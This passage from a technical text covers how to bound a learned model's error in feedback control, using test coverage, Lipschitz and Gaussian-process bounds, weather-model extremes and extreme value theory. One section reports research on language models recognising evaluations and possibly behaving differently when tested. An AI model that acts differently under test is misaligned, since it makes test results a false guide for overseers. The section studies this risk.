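Another cause is the loss of failed tests. Suppose the drone team made 302 flights but discarded three because the drone crashed and the team lost its logs. Those flights probably had some of the largest errors. If the team counts them as worse than every recorded flight, 0.40 becomes the fourth-largest of 302 scores, and the limit on its exceedance probability rises from 1% to about 2.5%. Analysts introduce the same bias when they delete simulation runs that did not converge or readings that "look wrong".

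Conditions also change after the test. Cold weather weakens batteries and makes the air denser, so a summer test is weak evidence about errors in winter. Changing the hardware is worse, because it alters the true function. With new propellers, the same command in the same wind produces a different acceleration, and the model's error in that condition changes too. Neither inequality then applies, even if the mix of weather stays the same. If the team treats propeller type as one of the conditions, the density ratio is infinite because the new type never occurred in the test.

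### Controllers that steer into untested states

In a closed loop, the model's output affects which states the system visits next. A planner that compares thousands of paths and picks the one with the best predicted result will tend to choose paths whose results the model overestimates, so it may reach states with large errors much more often than a random test would. Retuning the controller changes the operating distribution, and a new error bound can too if the controller uses it to set safety margins. The team can avoid this circular dependence by setting the bound first, for example at 0.50, then building the controller around it and running the test flights with that controller.

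Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, construct a case in which an error at a single point makes a system unstable. A learned model converts a sensor reading, such as a camera image, into a position, and a controller acts on the result. Without control, the system is unstable because its position x grows by a factor a at every step. The model is correct everywhere between −r and r except at one point. It returns zero at that point, at the ends of the interval, and beyond them.

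For illustration, let a = 1.2 and r = 10, and put the faulty point at 5. The controller's input is a reference signal minus 1.2 times the perceived position:

1. The system starts at 0 and receives a reference of 5, which moves it to 5.
2. The next reference is 4. With a correct reading, the new position would be 1.2 × 5 + 4 − 1.2 × 5 = 4. The model returns 0 instead of 5, so the controller makes no correction and the system moves to 1.2 × 5 + 4 = 10.
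3. At 10, the model again returns 0. With no further reference or correction, the position grows to 12, then 14.4, and passes 60 after ten steps.

If the test positions came from a continuous distribution over the interval, the probability of drawing exactly 5 would be zero. The largest test error and the exceedance probability under the test distribution would therefore both be zero for any number of tests. In operation, however, one ordinary command takes the system to the faulty point, and a second command is enough to send it out of control.

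The example is contrived, because someone has to choose exactly those commands and few real models are wrong at only one point. But a small area where the model is wrong could cause the same problem if the controller often passed through it. Dean and Recht conclude that feedback control needs an error bound at every point, which is much harder to obtain than a bound on the average error. They collect their training data by driving the system to positions spread evenly over the region, so the data don't depend on where a controller goes.

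### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides a large comparison of model errors in ordinary and rare conditions. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each place on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. In the 2020 data, they found 162,751 cases that broke these records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. They counted each grid cell and time separately, so one heatwave can account for many cases.

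Over all the 2020 data, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all of them. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models tended to predict temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Someone who chose a model by its average error would often have picked one that did worse on the records.

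Zhang and colleagues attribute this to difficulty extrapolating beyond the training data, but two replies from October 2026 dispute that explanation. Each of the three AI models gives a single forecast, and a single-forecast model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a perfect forecast of that average is 38 °C, the actual temperature varies around it with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The temperature will break the record on about 2% of such days, and each time the forecast will be at least two degrees too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average would have errors that grow with the margin by which the record is broken. Zhang and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem of selecting cases by their outcome. They repeated the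 comparison for the operational version of GraphCast on cases selected by the forecasts, and HRES still did better.

The replies tested newer AI models that produce a range of forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two of them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles performed better on heat and cold records in most comparisons, although their advantage shrank for the largest wind records.

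The evidence therefore shows that the single-forecast models made much larger errors in record-breaking weather than their average performance would suggest, but it doesn't support a general claim that learned models fail in unprecedented weather. The cause of the errors matters a great deal when comparing models but little when setting an error bound, because the bound must cover an error whether it came from bad extrapolation or unpredictable weather. A drone team should likewise group its flights by measured wind rather than by how far the drone was blown off course, because any model would look poor on the flights with the largest deviations.

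The list of rare cases depends on how people measure them. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that switching reference data sets could reverse the ranking of models.

### Checks before operation

The first check is to write down the operating domain, which industry calls the *operational design domain*, and compare the test logs with it. For the drone, the domain might permit wind up to 12 m/s, loads up to 1 kg and descents up to 4 m/s. The comparison shows whether the team has left a whole range of conditions untested. It does not show how often each condition occurs in operation, and it can miss untested combinations. For example, the tests may include strong wind, heavy loads and fast descents, but never all three together.

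The team can then divide the domain into groups and count the tests in each. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes an approach from the car industry that divides the domain in this way and ties the parts to validation tests. If no test in a group exceeds the bound, the count alone determines how high the exceedance probability in that group could still be:

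| Independent tests in the group | Limit on the exceedance probability, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of variables. Five variables with three levels each make 243 combinations, so 299 flights would average little more than one per combination, and 59 in each would require 14,337 flights. Teams therefore have to group flights coarsely, by the conditions they think affect the error most, which can hide differences within a group. For example, all six strong-wind flights may have taken place at 8 m/s, near the bottom of a group that extends to 12. The counts also leave out anything the team did not record, such as turbulence behind buildings. Each limit in the table has its own chance of being false, so a team that uses 20 of them at 95% confidence should allow for one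 being wrong.

Once the team has field data, it can use a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one variable and compares the share of cases below each value in the two sets. With 299 test flights and 100 field flights, the largest difference between the shares must be at least about 16 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test would probably detect the drone's 18-point difference in strong wind, but it would usually miss a 5-point difference, even though that could raise the exceedance probability from 1% to 6%.

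With few readings, a non-significant result from a statistical test is weak evidence that the test set and field data have the same distribution. With millions of readings, the test will flag differences too small to matter. Testing one variable at a time can also miss a change in how variables combine. For example, wind and load might each have the same distribution in the test set and the field, even though heavy loads in strong wind occur only in the field.

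The team can compare all the variables together by training a classifier to separate test cases from field cases, then trying it on cases left out of training. A common measure of how well it separates them is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random field case a higher "field" score than a random test case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

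The AUROC also sets a minimum for the total variation distance. At any threshold, the share of field cases that the classifier labels "field" can exceed the share of test cases it labels "field" by at most TV. This limits the AUROC to 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, and rearranging gives

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

Ignoring sampling error, an AUROC of 0.75 means the distance is at least 0.29. The difference may be harmless, such as a new firmware number in the logs, so the team should check which variables the classifier used.

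A low AUROC is less informative, because the classifier may be poor or the difference may be rare. If 1% of operation consists of a condition absent from the test and the rest is identical, even the best possible classifier would reach an AUROC of only about 0.51. The exceedance probability could still rise from 1% to about 2%, or from 0.1% to about 1.1%. A smaller mismatch is enough to invalidate a stricter claim, and smaller mismatches are harder to detect.

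These comparisons use only the conditions, so they would not reveal how new propellers affect the errors. A supervised field trial measures the errors directly. If 100 independent flights, sampled to match how the drone will be used, all have errors below 0.40, then the probability that an operating flight exceeds 0.40 is at most 3%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds whatever the distribution of the original test. If the team knows how the test and operating distributions differ, it can also reweight the original results.

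### Language models that recognize tests

A language model may itself be able to distinguish test inputs from real ones, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports results from an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, in which nine leading models had to separate evaluations from ordinary use. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.95 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.68 between the two groups of agent transcripts. At that distance, the 1% limit from a test would be almost useless in operation without further assumptions. This distance applies to the transcripts in that benchmark, and other tests may resemble real use more closely.

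A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* treats the ability to recognize a test separately from the tendency to act on that recognition, which is harder to measure. But if a model does behave differently, its largest test error may be a poor guide to its errors in use, even on tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

Reading a model's output is a poor way to check for evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench*, models without a separate reasoning stage mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognize the test. Other studies, including *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), examine the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this for six models. In each, a linear classifier trained on the activations separated test prompts from deployment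 prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

### What regulators require of test data

EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It also expects controls on the collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness of the data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) quotes guidance that the operational design domain must provide "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". Developers are therefore meant to define the domain first and then choose data to suit it, which makes it harder to fit the domain to whatever data they already have.

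EASA published the latest issue of its concept paper, which is guidance and not law, in June 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it extends the earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and what EASA calls advanced automation. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and closed the public consultation in March 2026, but had not issued its responses when AVweb reported on the rules in September.

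EASA wrote those proposals in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires. These duties do not apply yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the revised dates as December 2027 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. For civil aviation, the Act relies mainly on the sector's own legislation, so EASA's rules will determine most of what aircraft developers have to do.

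Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", and what is sufficient depends on the claim. The drone team's six strong-wind flights are enough to support a limit of 10% in operation but not one of 1%. How to demonstrate representativeness has been a research problem for some time. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) lists data quality and representativeness among seven main challenges for certification, and EASA later made data completeness and representativeness the first task of a research project that ran from 2022 to 2024.

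The Act also recognizes the closed-loop problem to some extent. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm health and safety, infringe fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. In the wording EASA reproduces, this requirement applies "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A controller built on a learned model fits that description because each command helps determine the next state on which the model must make a prediction.

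## Covering the state space and bounding the error between tests

A representative test set bounds how often errors exceed M, but a controller may keep returning to the few states where they do. A designer therefore needs an error bound that holds at every point of the operating domain. Tests alone cannot provide one, because some points always remain untested and the error there could be any size. The bound requires tests near every part of the domain and an assumed limit on how fast the error changes from one point to the next.

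### The largest error plus an allowance for the gaps

The *coverage gap*, h, also called dispersion, is the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest test point. The *Lipschitz constant* of the error, L, is the most the difference f − g can change per unit of distance. It may be much smaller than the Lipschitz constant of the true function, because the error is almost flat where the model reproduces a steep slope correctly.

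Take any point x in the domain and let t be the nearest test point. The triangle inequality, by which the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, gives

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖(f(x) − g(x)) − (f(t) − g(t))‖ + ‖f(t) − g(t)‖.

The first term on the right is at most L times the distance from x to t, and so at most L·h. The second is a test error, and so at most M. Since this holds for every x,

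M ≤ E ≤ M + L·h.

Without more information, M + L·h is the lowest possible upper limit on the error. If every test had error M, the error could rise at rate L with distance from the nearest test and reach M + L·h at the point farthest from the tests, where that distance is h.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the bound with a straight line fitted to a curve between −1 and 2. The largest error at the data points is 0.1161, the coverage gap is 0.3633 and the Lipschitz constant of the error is 0.1919. The bound is 0.1161 + 0.1919 × 0.3633, which the paper gives as 0.1859. The second term, which allows for the gaps between data points, adds 60% to the largest observed error.

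The data points in this example are the ones used to fit the line. Reusing them would invalidate a guarantee based on N independent tests, but the bound here still holds because its derivation uses only the error at each point and the error's rate of change. If a network fits its training points exactly but swings widely between them, M is zero and L is large, so the bound can still be large.

The derivation does not require the test points to be independent. So all 897,000 logged readings in the invented drone example count as separate test points, although readings from one flight lie close together and do little to reduce the gap. Measurement noise of up to ν raises the upper limit to M + ν + L·h.

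### Choosing extra tests for the drone

Suppose the drone's error depends only on wind speed, load and rate of descent, each scaled so that its permitted range runs from 0 to 1. The readings leave a coverage gap of 0.15, and the error changes by at most 1 m/s² per unit of distance. The worst-case error is then at most 0.40 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.55 m/s². The controller tolerates only 0.50 m/s², so the team cannot yet rely on it.

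One remedy is to reduce the gap to 0.10 everywhere. On a regular grid, a gap of 0.15 requires six levels of each variable, or 216 points, and a gap of 0.10 requires nine levels, or 729 points. If none of the new readings exceeds 0.40, the bound falls to 0.50.

The team can manage with fewer tests by calculating a separate bound for each point, as *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* does. Each data point i has a known error e(i), so the error at x is at most e(i) + L‖x − x(i)‖. This is true for every i, and the smallest of these values is therefore also a valid bound:

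e(x) ≤ min over i of [e(i) + L‖x − x(i)‖].

Every point in the drone's domain is within 0.15 of a reading. If that reading has an error of 0.35 or less, the bound at the point is 0.50 or less, so only the areas around readings above 0.35 may need more tests. The team can fly where the calculated bound is highest, recalculate, and repeat until the bound is at most 0.50 everywhere. A new reading of 0.45 would guarantee a bound of 0.50 or less only for points within 0.05 of it. Any reading above 0.50 would disprove the controller's assumption.

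The team can choose each test here based on earlier results, but doing so would break the guarantee for independent draws. It should therefore count only its 299 random flights, not these extra ones, when it states how often errors exceed a limit.

These figures assume a constant of 1. If the true constant were 2, the original gap would give a bound of 0.70, and the team would need a gap of 0.05 to lower the bound to 0.50.

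### Planning with the bound

Knuth and colleagues built a motion planner around the bound. It works in a *trusted domain*, the set of all combinations of state and command within a set distance of selected training points. The selection leaves out points where the model had large errors, but if such a point still falls inside the domain, the model's error there counts towards the maximum.

The planner tries random commands and keeps a step only if it passes three checks. The predicted state must lie far enough inside the trusted domain that an error of the permitted size cannot take the robot out of it. No obstacle may lie within the error bound of the planned state. Finally, from anywhere within the error bound, there must be a correction that the learned model predicts will return the robot to the plan in one step.

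At each step, the controller measures the state and gives the command that should take the robot exactly to the next planned state. The robot misses that state by the model's error on that one step, so errors do not accumulate and the robot stays within the error bound of its plan throughout the run. This method requires the learned model to have at least as many control inputs as states, which is true of an arm with commanded joint velocities but not of an ordinary drone with four rotors.

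Knuth and colleagues tested the planner in three noise-free simulations against a baseline that omitted the trusted domain and the check for a one-step correction:

| System | Pairs of start and goal, or runs | Error bound | Worst distance from plan, with the bound | Worst distance from plan, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Six-dimensional quadrotor | 100 | 0.134 | 0.011 | 153 |
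| Seven-joint robot arm | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

For the quadrotor, Knuth and colleagues give 0.011 in their text and 0.008 in their table. With obstacles added, the quadrotor had no collisions in 500 plans, and the arm had none in 20. On the first two systems, they gave the baseline an advantage by also running it with a model trained on the full data set and reporting the smaller of the two errors. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the error bound, because the baseline also lacked the feedback check. Without feedback, plans made with the bound strayed by an average of 12.8 on the two-dimensional system, compared with 10.4 for the baseline.

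The distance from the plan equals the model's error on one step, so the runs also show how far the bound exceeded the actual errors. On the quadrotor, the bound was about 12 times the largest error. In the arm's obstacle trials, the largest error was 0.107 and the bound was 0.111, so a slightly lower estimate of the constant could have put the bound below that error.

*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* removes the requirement for as many controls as states by using a controller that reduces deviations gradually. As the robot strays from its plan, it may move farther from the training data, where the error bound is larger, and a larger error can make it stray farther. The designer has to show that the controller reduces deviations faster than this process increases them, which is harder when L is large. A single bound for the whole space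 would be useless because it would have to cover the large errors far from the data, making the region around each plan too wide for the planner to find any path. The test cases included a 22-dimensional task in which a robot manipulated a deformable object.

### The cost of coverage in many dimensions

Dividing each side of a unit cube into ten equal intervals and testing at the centre of every cell puts a test within 0.05 of every point in each coordinate. This takes 10^d tests in d dimensions, or 1,000 in three, a million in six and a trillion in twelve. At 100 tests a second, a trillion would take more than 300 years. The guarantee for independent tests doesn't require more tests as the dimension grows, but it allows some errors above the largest test error.

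The straight-line gap also grows with dimension. The corner of a cell is 0.05√d from its centre, or 0.17 in twelve dimensions. Random tests are less efficient than a grid because they leave some cells untested. In three dimensions, it takes about 7,500 random tests on average to reach all 1,000 cells.

Knuth and colleagues trained their quadrotor model on nine million points. The model has twelve inputs, six for the state and six for the commands, so even a grid with four values of each would have almost 17 million points. Their bound was still small because the error's estimated Lipschitz constant was only about 0.2 and the trusted domain excluded anything far from the data. When a model has many inputs, an accurate model and a restricted domain tighten the bound more than any feasible number of tests.

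Coverage also takes fewer tests when only a few inputs affect the error much. If a separate constant limits how fast the error changes along each input, the allowance for the gaps is at most the sum of each constant times the largest distance to a tested value of that input. Suppose three inputs have a constant of 1 and nine others have a constant of 0.01. Testing the first three at ten levels each, with the others fixed at the middle of their range, takes 1,000 tests instead of the trillion needed to vary all twelve this way. The allowance is 3 × 0.05 for the three important inputs plus 9 × 0.5 × 0.01 for the rest, a total of 0.195. The team must have good reason to believe the nine constants are small, since these tests never vary those inputs.

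Images appear to be the hardest case, because each one contains many thousands of numbers. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of the difficulty by treating the image as a function of the vehicle's state. If the same position always produces the same image, the error in the estimated position is a function of the true position, and the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the state, not on the number of pixels. On a real road, light, weather and other traffic also change the image, so they would have to be controlled or counted as further dimensions.

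### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from data

For a learned model, the engineer seldom knows L and usually estimates it from the data. The change in error between any two test points, divided by the distance between them, cannot exceed L. The largest ratio observed is therefore a lower bound on L, and using it in place of L in M + L·h may give a number lower than the true worst-case error E.

Tests that underestimate the largest error tend to underestimate the Lipschitz constant too. Suppose that a model with one input has an error of 0.10 at every test, that the tests are 0.1 apart, and that between two of them the error rises to 1.10 in a spike 0.04 wide. All the observed slopes are zero, so the calculated bound is 0.10. The true constant is 50, because the error rises by 1 over a distance of 0.02. No test fell inside the spike, so the tests missed both its height and its slope, and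 the bound includes no allowance for the gap that contains it.

*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* tests how underestimating the constant affects the bound. A network learned the function 10·cos(x) from data with 5% noise. With the full estimated constant, 1.5% of test values fell outside the bound, which the paper attributes to the noise. This rose to 6.6% with half the constant and 44.5% with a tenth of it. The network's average accuracy was almost the same each time, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the underestimate.

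Knuth and colleagues estimate the constant statistically. They draw pairs of points in batches, record the largest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima. If the fit passes a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, they take the estimated upper limit as the constant and add a margin, chosen so that the result has a 2.5% probability of being too low. On the quadrotor, the estimate was 0.205 and the margin 0.011. Their planner needs three such constants, so the probability that all are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93%.

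This is better than using the largest slope unchanged, but the 93% depends on extreme value theory, the statistics of sample maxima, and holds only in the limit of very large batches. Passing the fit test is weak support because the test only compares the chosen distribution with the slopes in the sample. If no pair of points lands on a narrow spike, the fit can be excellent and the estimated constant far too low. For one of the arm's models, the method used only 275 points.

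Noise, by contrast, inflates the estimated constant. If two drone readings lie 0.001 apart and noise alone makes their errors differ by 0.02 m/s², the slope between them is 20. More data bring closer pairs and steeper slopes, so the estimate grows without limit. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) applied the earlier method to a simulated quadrotor, a small real quadrotor and a real wheeled robot. In all three cases the fitted distribution had no upper limit, so the estimated constant and the error bound were both infinite.

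If the team knows that noise never exceeds ν, it can subtract 2ν from each difference before dividing by the distance, which removes the false slopes caused by noise. The result is still only a lower bound on L. In the 2022 paper, Knuth and colleagues stop using the Lipschitz constant of the error. They train one network to predict the average motion and another to predict how far the real motion may depart from it at each state and command. They then estimate the most that the second network could underestimate this departure anywhere in the domain, and add that constant to its predictions.

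The wheeled robot drove eight plans three times each without hitting any of the barrels around it. With a planner that used the same model but checked only the planned path for collisions, with no allowance for error, the robot hit barrels in 40% of 15 runs. The method works with noisy hardware, but it now relies on random sampling of the domain and a statistical estimate of the largest value, instead of calculating the possible error between tests from a known rate of change. It also assumes that the noise has a limit.

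### Local slopes

The derivation of the bound compares each point with only one test point, so it does not require a limit on the slope between every pair of points. Dean and colleagues therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with a local one. They require only that, for any x within a radius r of a training point t, the errors at x and t differ by at most S times the distance between x and t. They estimate S by sampling densely around t and taking the largest slope measured from t, which they call Ŝ.

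Ŝ is again a sample maximum, but Dean and colleagues show how much to add to it. Suppose that every point within the radius has a sample within ε of it. Let x be the point where the slope from t is steepest, and assume that it lies at least τ from t. The nearest sample is at most ε farther from t than x is, so its error differs from the error at t by at most Ŝ times the distance from t to x, plus Ŝ·ε. Moving from the sample to x changes the error by at most another L·ε, where L is the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing by the distance from t to x gives

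S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + L·ε/τ.

For example, if Ŝ is 0.5, ε is 0.01, τ is 0.1 and L is 2, then S is at most 0.75. This bound still depends on the unknown L, but L is multiplied by only 0.1, so a rough overestimate is good enough. Using 3 instead of 2 for L would raise the bound only to 0.85.

The number of samples around each training point is about (r/ε)^d. If the radius is ten times the spacing, the team must collect about 1,000 samples per training point in three dimensions and a million in six. The method is therefore practical when the state has a few dimensions and the simulator or vehicle can return to chosen places. It also cannot account for a spike very close to a training point, because the formula assumes the steepest slope occurs at least τ away.

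### Bounds that widen with distance from the data

Some methods build into the learned model an error bound that grows with distance from the training data. The simplest version uses the fact that the Lipschitz constant of the error is at most the sum of the constants of the true function and the model. A designer can limit the model's constant during training by rescaling the network's weights, a technique called spectral normalization. If the true function and the model both have a constant of at most K, the error at any point is at most 2K times the distance to the nearest training point, plus an allowance for the error at that training point. Someone who knows K from physics, perhaps from the maximum force a motor can produce, does not need to estimate slopes.

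*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* refines this idea for networks that end in splines, smooth curves made from polynomial pieces. It bounds the error of each part of the network separately and combines the results. The guarantee requires a valid constant for the true function, but the experiments use a constant estimated from the training data, so their bounds are guaranteed to cover the worst case only if that estimate is valid.

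A *Gaussian process* also gives a band that widens away from the data. It is a regression method that returns a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at each point. The user chooses a kernel, a function that determines how strongly the values at two points are related. There is a worst-case bound for this method too. If the true function belongs to the class that the kernel defines and has a norm of at most B in that class, then with noise-free data

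|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·σ(x)

at every point. The norm measures how large and how rough the function is by the kernel's standard. Here σ(x) replaces the distance to the data and B replaces the Lipschitz constant. B is no easier to find. With noisy data, the multiplier must be larger and the bound holds only with a chosen probability.

Many users skip B and plot a band of three standard deviations. This band relies on a different assumption, that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process with the chosen kernel. If that were so, the band would contain the true value at any one point with a probability of about 99.7%. But a real machine's true function is not such a draw, and users normally fit the kernel's settings to the same data.

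The spline-network paper compares the two approaches on the function cos(x), with 1,000 training points. The Gaussian process was among the most accurate methods, but its three-standard-deviation band had an average width of only 0.02 and missed the true value at 36% of the test points. The spline network's band missed none, but its average width was 2.07, slightly more than the function's whole range of −1 to 1. Such a band satisfies the definition of a bound but would be of almost no use to an engineer.

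A second experiment removed all training data from the middle of the domain, where the function had a bump. The bands from two neural networks with approximate Gaussian processes in their last layer missed the true value at 54% to 98% of points in the gap. The exact Gaussian process's bands missed it at no points for four of the five functions tested and at 7.5% of points for the fifth. The spline network's bands, again much wider, missed it at no points for any function. Bands based on distance are safer where data are missing if the constant is high enough, but they may be too wide to use.

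### A robot whose motion varies at random

All these bounds become harder to apply when the same state and command can lead to different results. Akella and colleagues expressed the gap between simulator and robot as a single number. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap instead made it depend on the state and the command, assuming that the system being modelled was deterministic. They later tested a controller based on that gap on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with random variation in its motion. In 1,000 runs from one starting position, the robot collided with obstacles 44 times.

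Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, propose a version for random motion. It compares a simple set of equations with a detailed simulator in four steps:

1. Choose sample states so that every state lies within 0.017 of one. There are only 441 possible commands, so the method can try them all and leaves no gap between commands.
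2. For each state and command, run the simulator 1,000 times for one step of 0.01 seconds and average the results.
3. Fit a simple function of state and command that is at least as large as the average discrepancy at every sample, plus a margin for the error in averaging.
4. Add a Lipschitz constant multiplied by 0.017 to cover the states between samples, and a second margin for averaging.

A controller designed with this bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting position. By the formula for N independent tests, its collision rate from there is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The observed rate under the earlier gap was 4.4%. This is a clear improvement, although it applies to only one starting position in a simulator.

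The formal guarantee, however, covers only the average trajectory, which can avoid an obstacle even if some individual runs hit it. Sangeerth and colleagues give its probability as 95.95%, but putting the paper's printed constants into their formula gives a lower figure. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from data, so the true values may be higher.

The fitted bound is also almost constant, although its form allows it to vary with the state. For each position coordinate it is about 0.112 everywhere, roughly 11 times as far as the robot can travel in one step at its highest commanded speed. The robot may therefore have avoided collisions more because the margin was large than because the bound depended on the state. In a second case study, a simulated pendulum, the controller based on the earlier gap let the pendulum leave its permitted range. With the new bound, the average of 1,000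 runs stayed within that range.

### Contact and other jumps

Smoothness fails when a small change in the state causes a sudden change in the result. The most common case in robotics is contact. Suppose a ball is falling at 1 m/s just above a hard floor, and gravity's effect during one time step is small enough to ignore. If the ball starts slightly too high to reach the floor within the step, its velocity at the end is −1 m/s. If it starts slightly lower, it bounces and may be moving upwards at 0.8 m/s. The true result then jumps by 1.8 m/s between two almost identical states.

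A continuous model cannot reproduce this jump. It must give nearly the same prediction on both sides, so on one side its error is at least half the jump, or 0.9 m/s. The error has no finite Lipschitz constant, so M + L·h gives no bound. Tests could easily miss the large errors, because they may occur only in a thin layer of states.

Real surfaces give slightly, so the true function may be continuous but extremely steep. Suppose a 2 kg drone has landing gear with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. Each millimetre of compression adds 10 N, which changes the acceleration by 5 m/s². If the model does not capture this, every height near touchdown must be within 0.02 mm of a test to keep the allowance for gaps at 0.10 m/s². Dry friction has a similar effect when sliding reverses direction, and so does software that switches between control modes. A sharp corner without a jump, such as when a motor reaches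 its maximum force, is harmless because the slope stays finite.

A jump looks much like noise in the data, because both make the slope between two points grow as the points get closer. Repeating a test can distinguish them, because noise changes the reading each time, while a deterministic system with a jump gives the same result whenever the test is repeated on the same side. This works only if the team can reproduce the state precisely enough to stay on that side.

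The usual remedy is to divide the domain into separate modes, such as flight and ground contact, and apply the bound within each, using only tests from that mode. The model then needs its own rule for switching between modes. If the model switches at a height of 10 mm but the real drone touches down at 12 mm, the model is in the wrong mode between those heights, and its error there may be as large as the full jump. The designer must either exclude that range from the operating domain or bound the jump using a physical limit, such as the greatest force the landing gear can exert.

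If neither is possible, the guarantee for independent draws still holds, since its proof does not assume smoothness. In the drone example, the team could include landings among its random test flights and bound how often errors exceed the largest test error, but it could not bound the error for every landing.

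## Extrapolating beyond the largest observed error

A team that cannot bound how fast the error changes between tests cannot calculate M + L·h, but it can still look at how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose that 30 of the drone's 299 flights scored above 0.30 m/s², three scored above 0.37, and the largest score was 0.40. The team can use *extreme value theory* to extend this pattern past 0.40 and estimate how often a flight would score above 0.50, or the highest score any flight could reach. These estimates are valid only if the pattern continues, while the formula for N independent tests does not require this.

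### The shape of the tail

Choose a high threshold u and consider only the errors above it. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the amounts by which these errors exceed u approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*, whatever the distribution of the errors as a whole, provided it meets some mild conditions. The approximation improves as u approaches the largest possible error. For an excess of y or more, it gives

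P(e > u + y, given e > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ).

The scale σ measures how far errors typically go beyond u. The shape γ determines what happens further out:

- If γ is positive, the probability falls like a power of y and never reaches zero, so the error has no upper limit.
- If γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). The probability falls by the same factor with each equal step in y, and again there is no limit.
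- If γ is negative, the probability reaches zero at y = σ/|γ|, so the largest possible error, or *endpoint*, is x* = u + σ/|γ|.

A learned model's error is usually bounded. Junike and Oesting argue that if a network and the true function are both continuous on a closed, bounded domain, they can differ only by a finite amount. A positive γ would give arbitrarily large errors some probability, so γ must be zero or negative. It can be zero even for a bounded error if errors close to the limit are extremely rare. The endpoint is the largest error that the test distribution can produce. It equals the true worst-case error E only if tests can fall arbitrarily close to every point of the domain.

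The shape also depends on the number of inputs. Suppose tests are spread evenly over d inputs and the error has one smooth peak inside the domain. Near the peak, the error falls with the square of the distance, so the points where the error is within δ of its maximum fill a volume proportional to δ^(d/2), and γ = −2/d. With two inputs, one in ten of the errors above the threshold u lies in the top tenth of the range between u and x*. With twelve inputs, only one in a million does, so the data contain almost no information about where the range ends.

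### Fitting the tail

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the threshold. A low one includes ordinary errors that do not follow the Pareto formula, while a high one leaves few errors to fit. Junike and Oesting suggest that the top 1% is often reasonable.
2. Fit γ and σ to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable.
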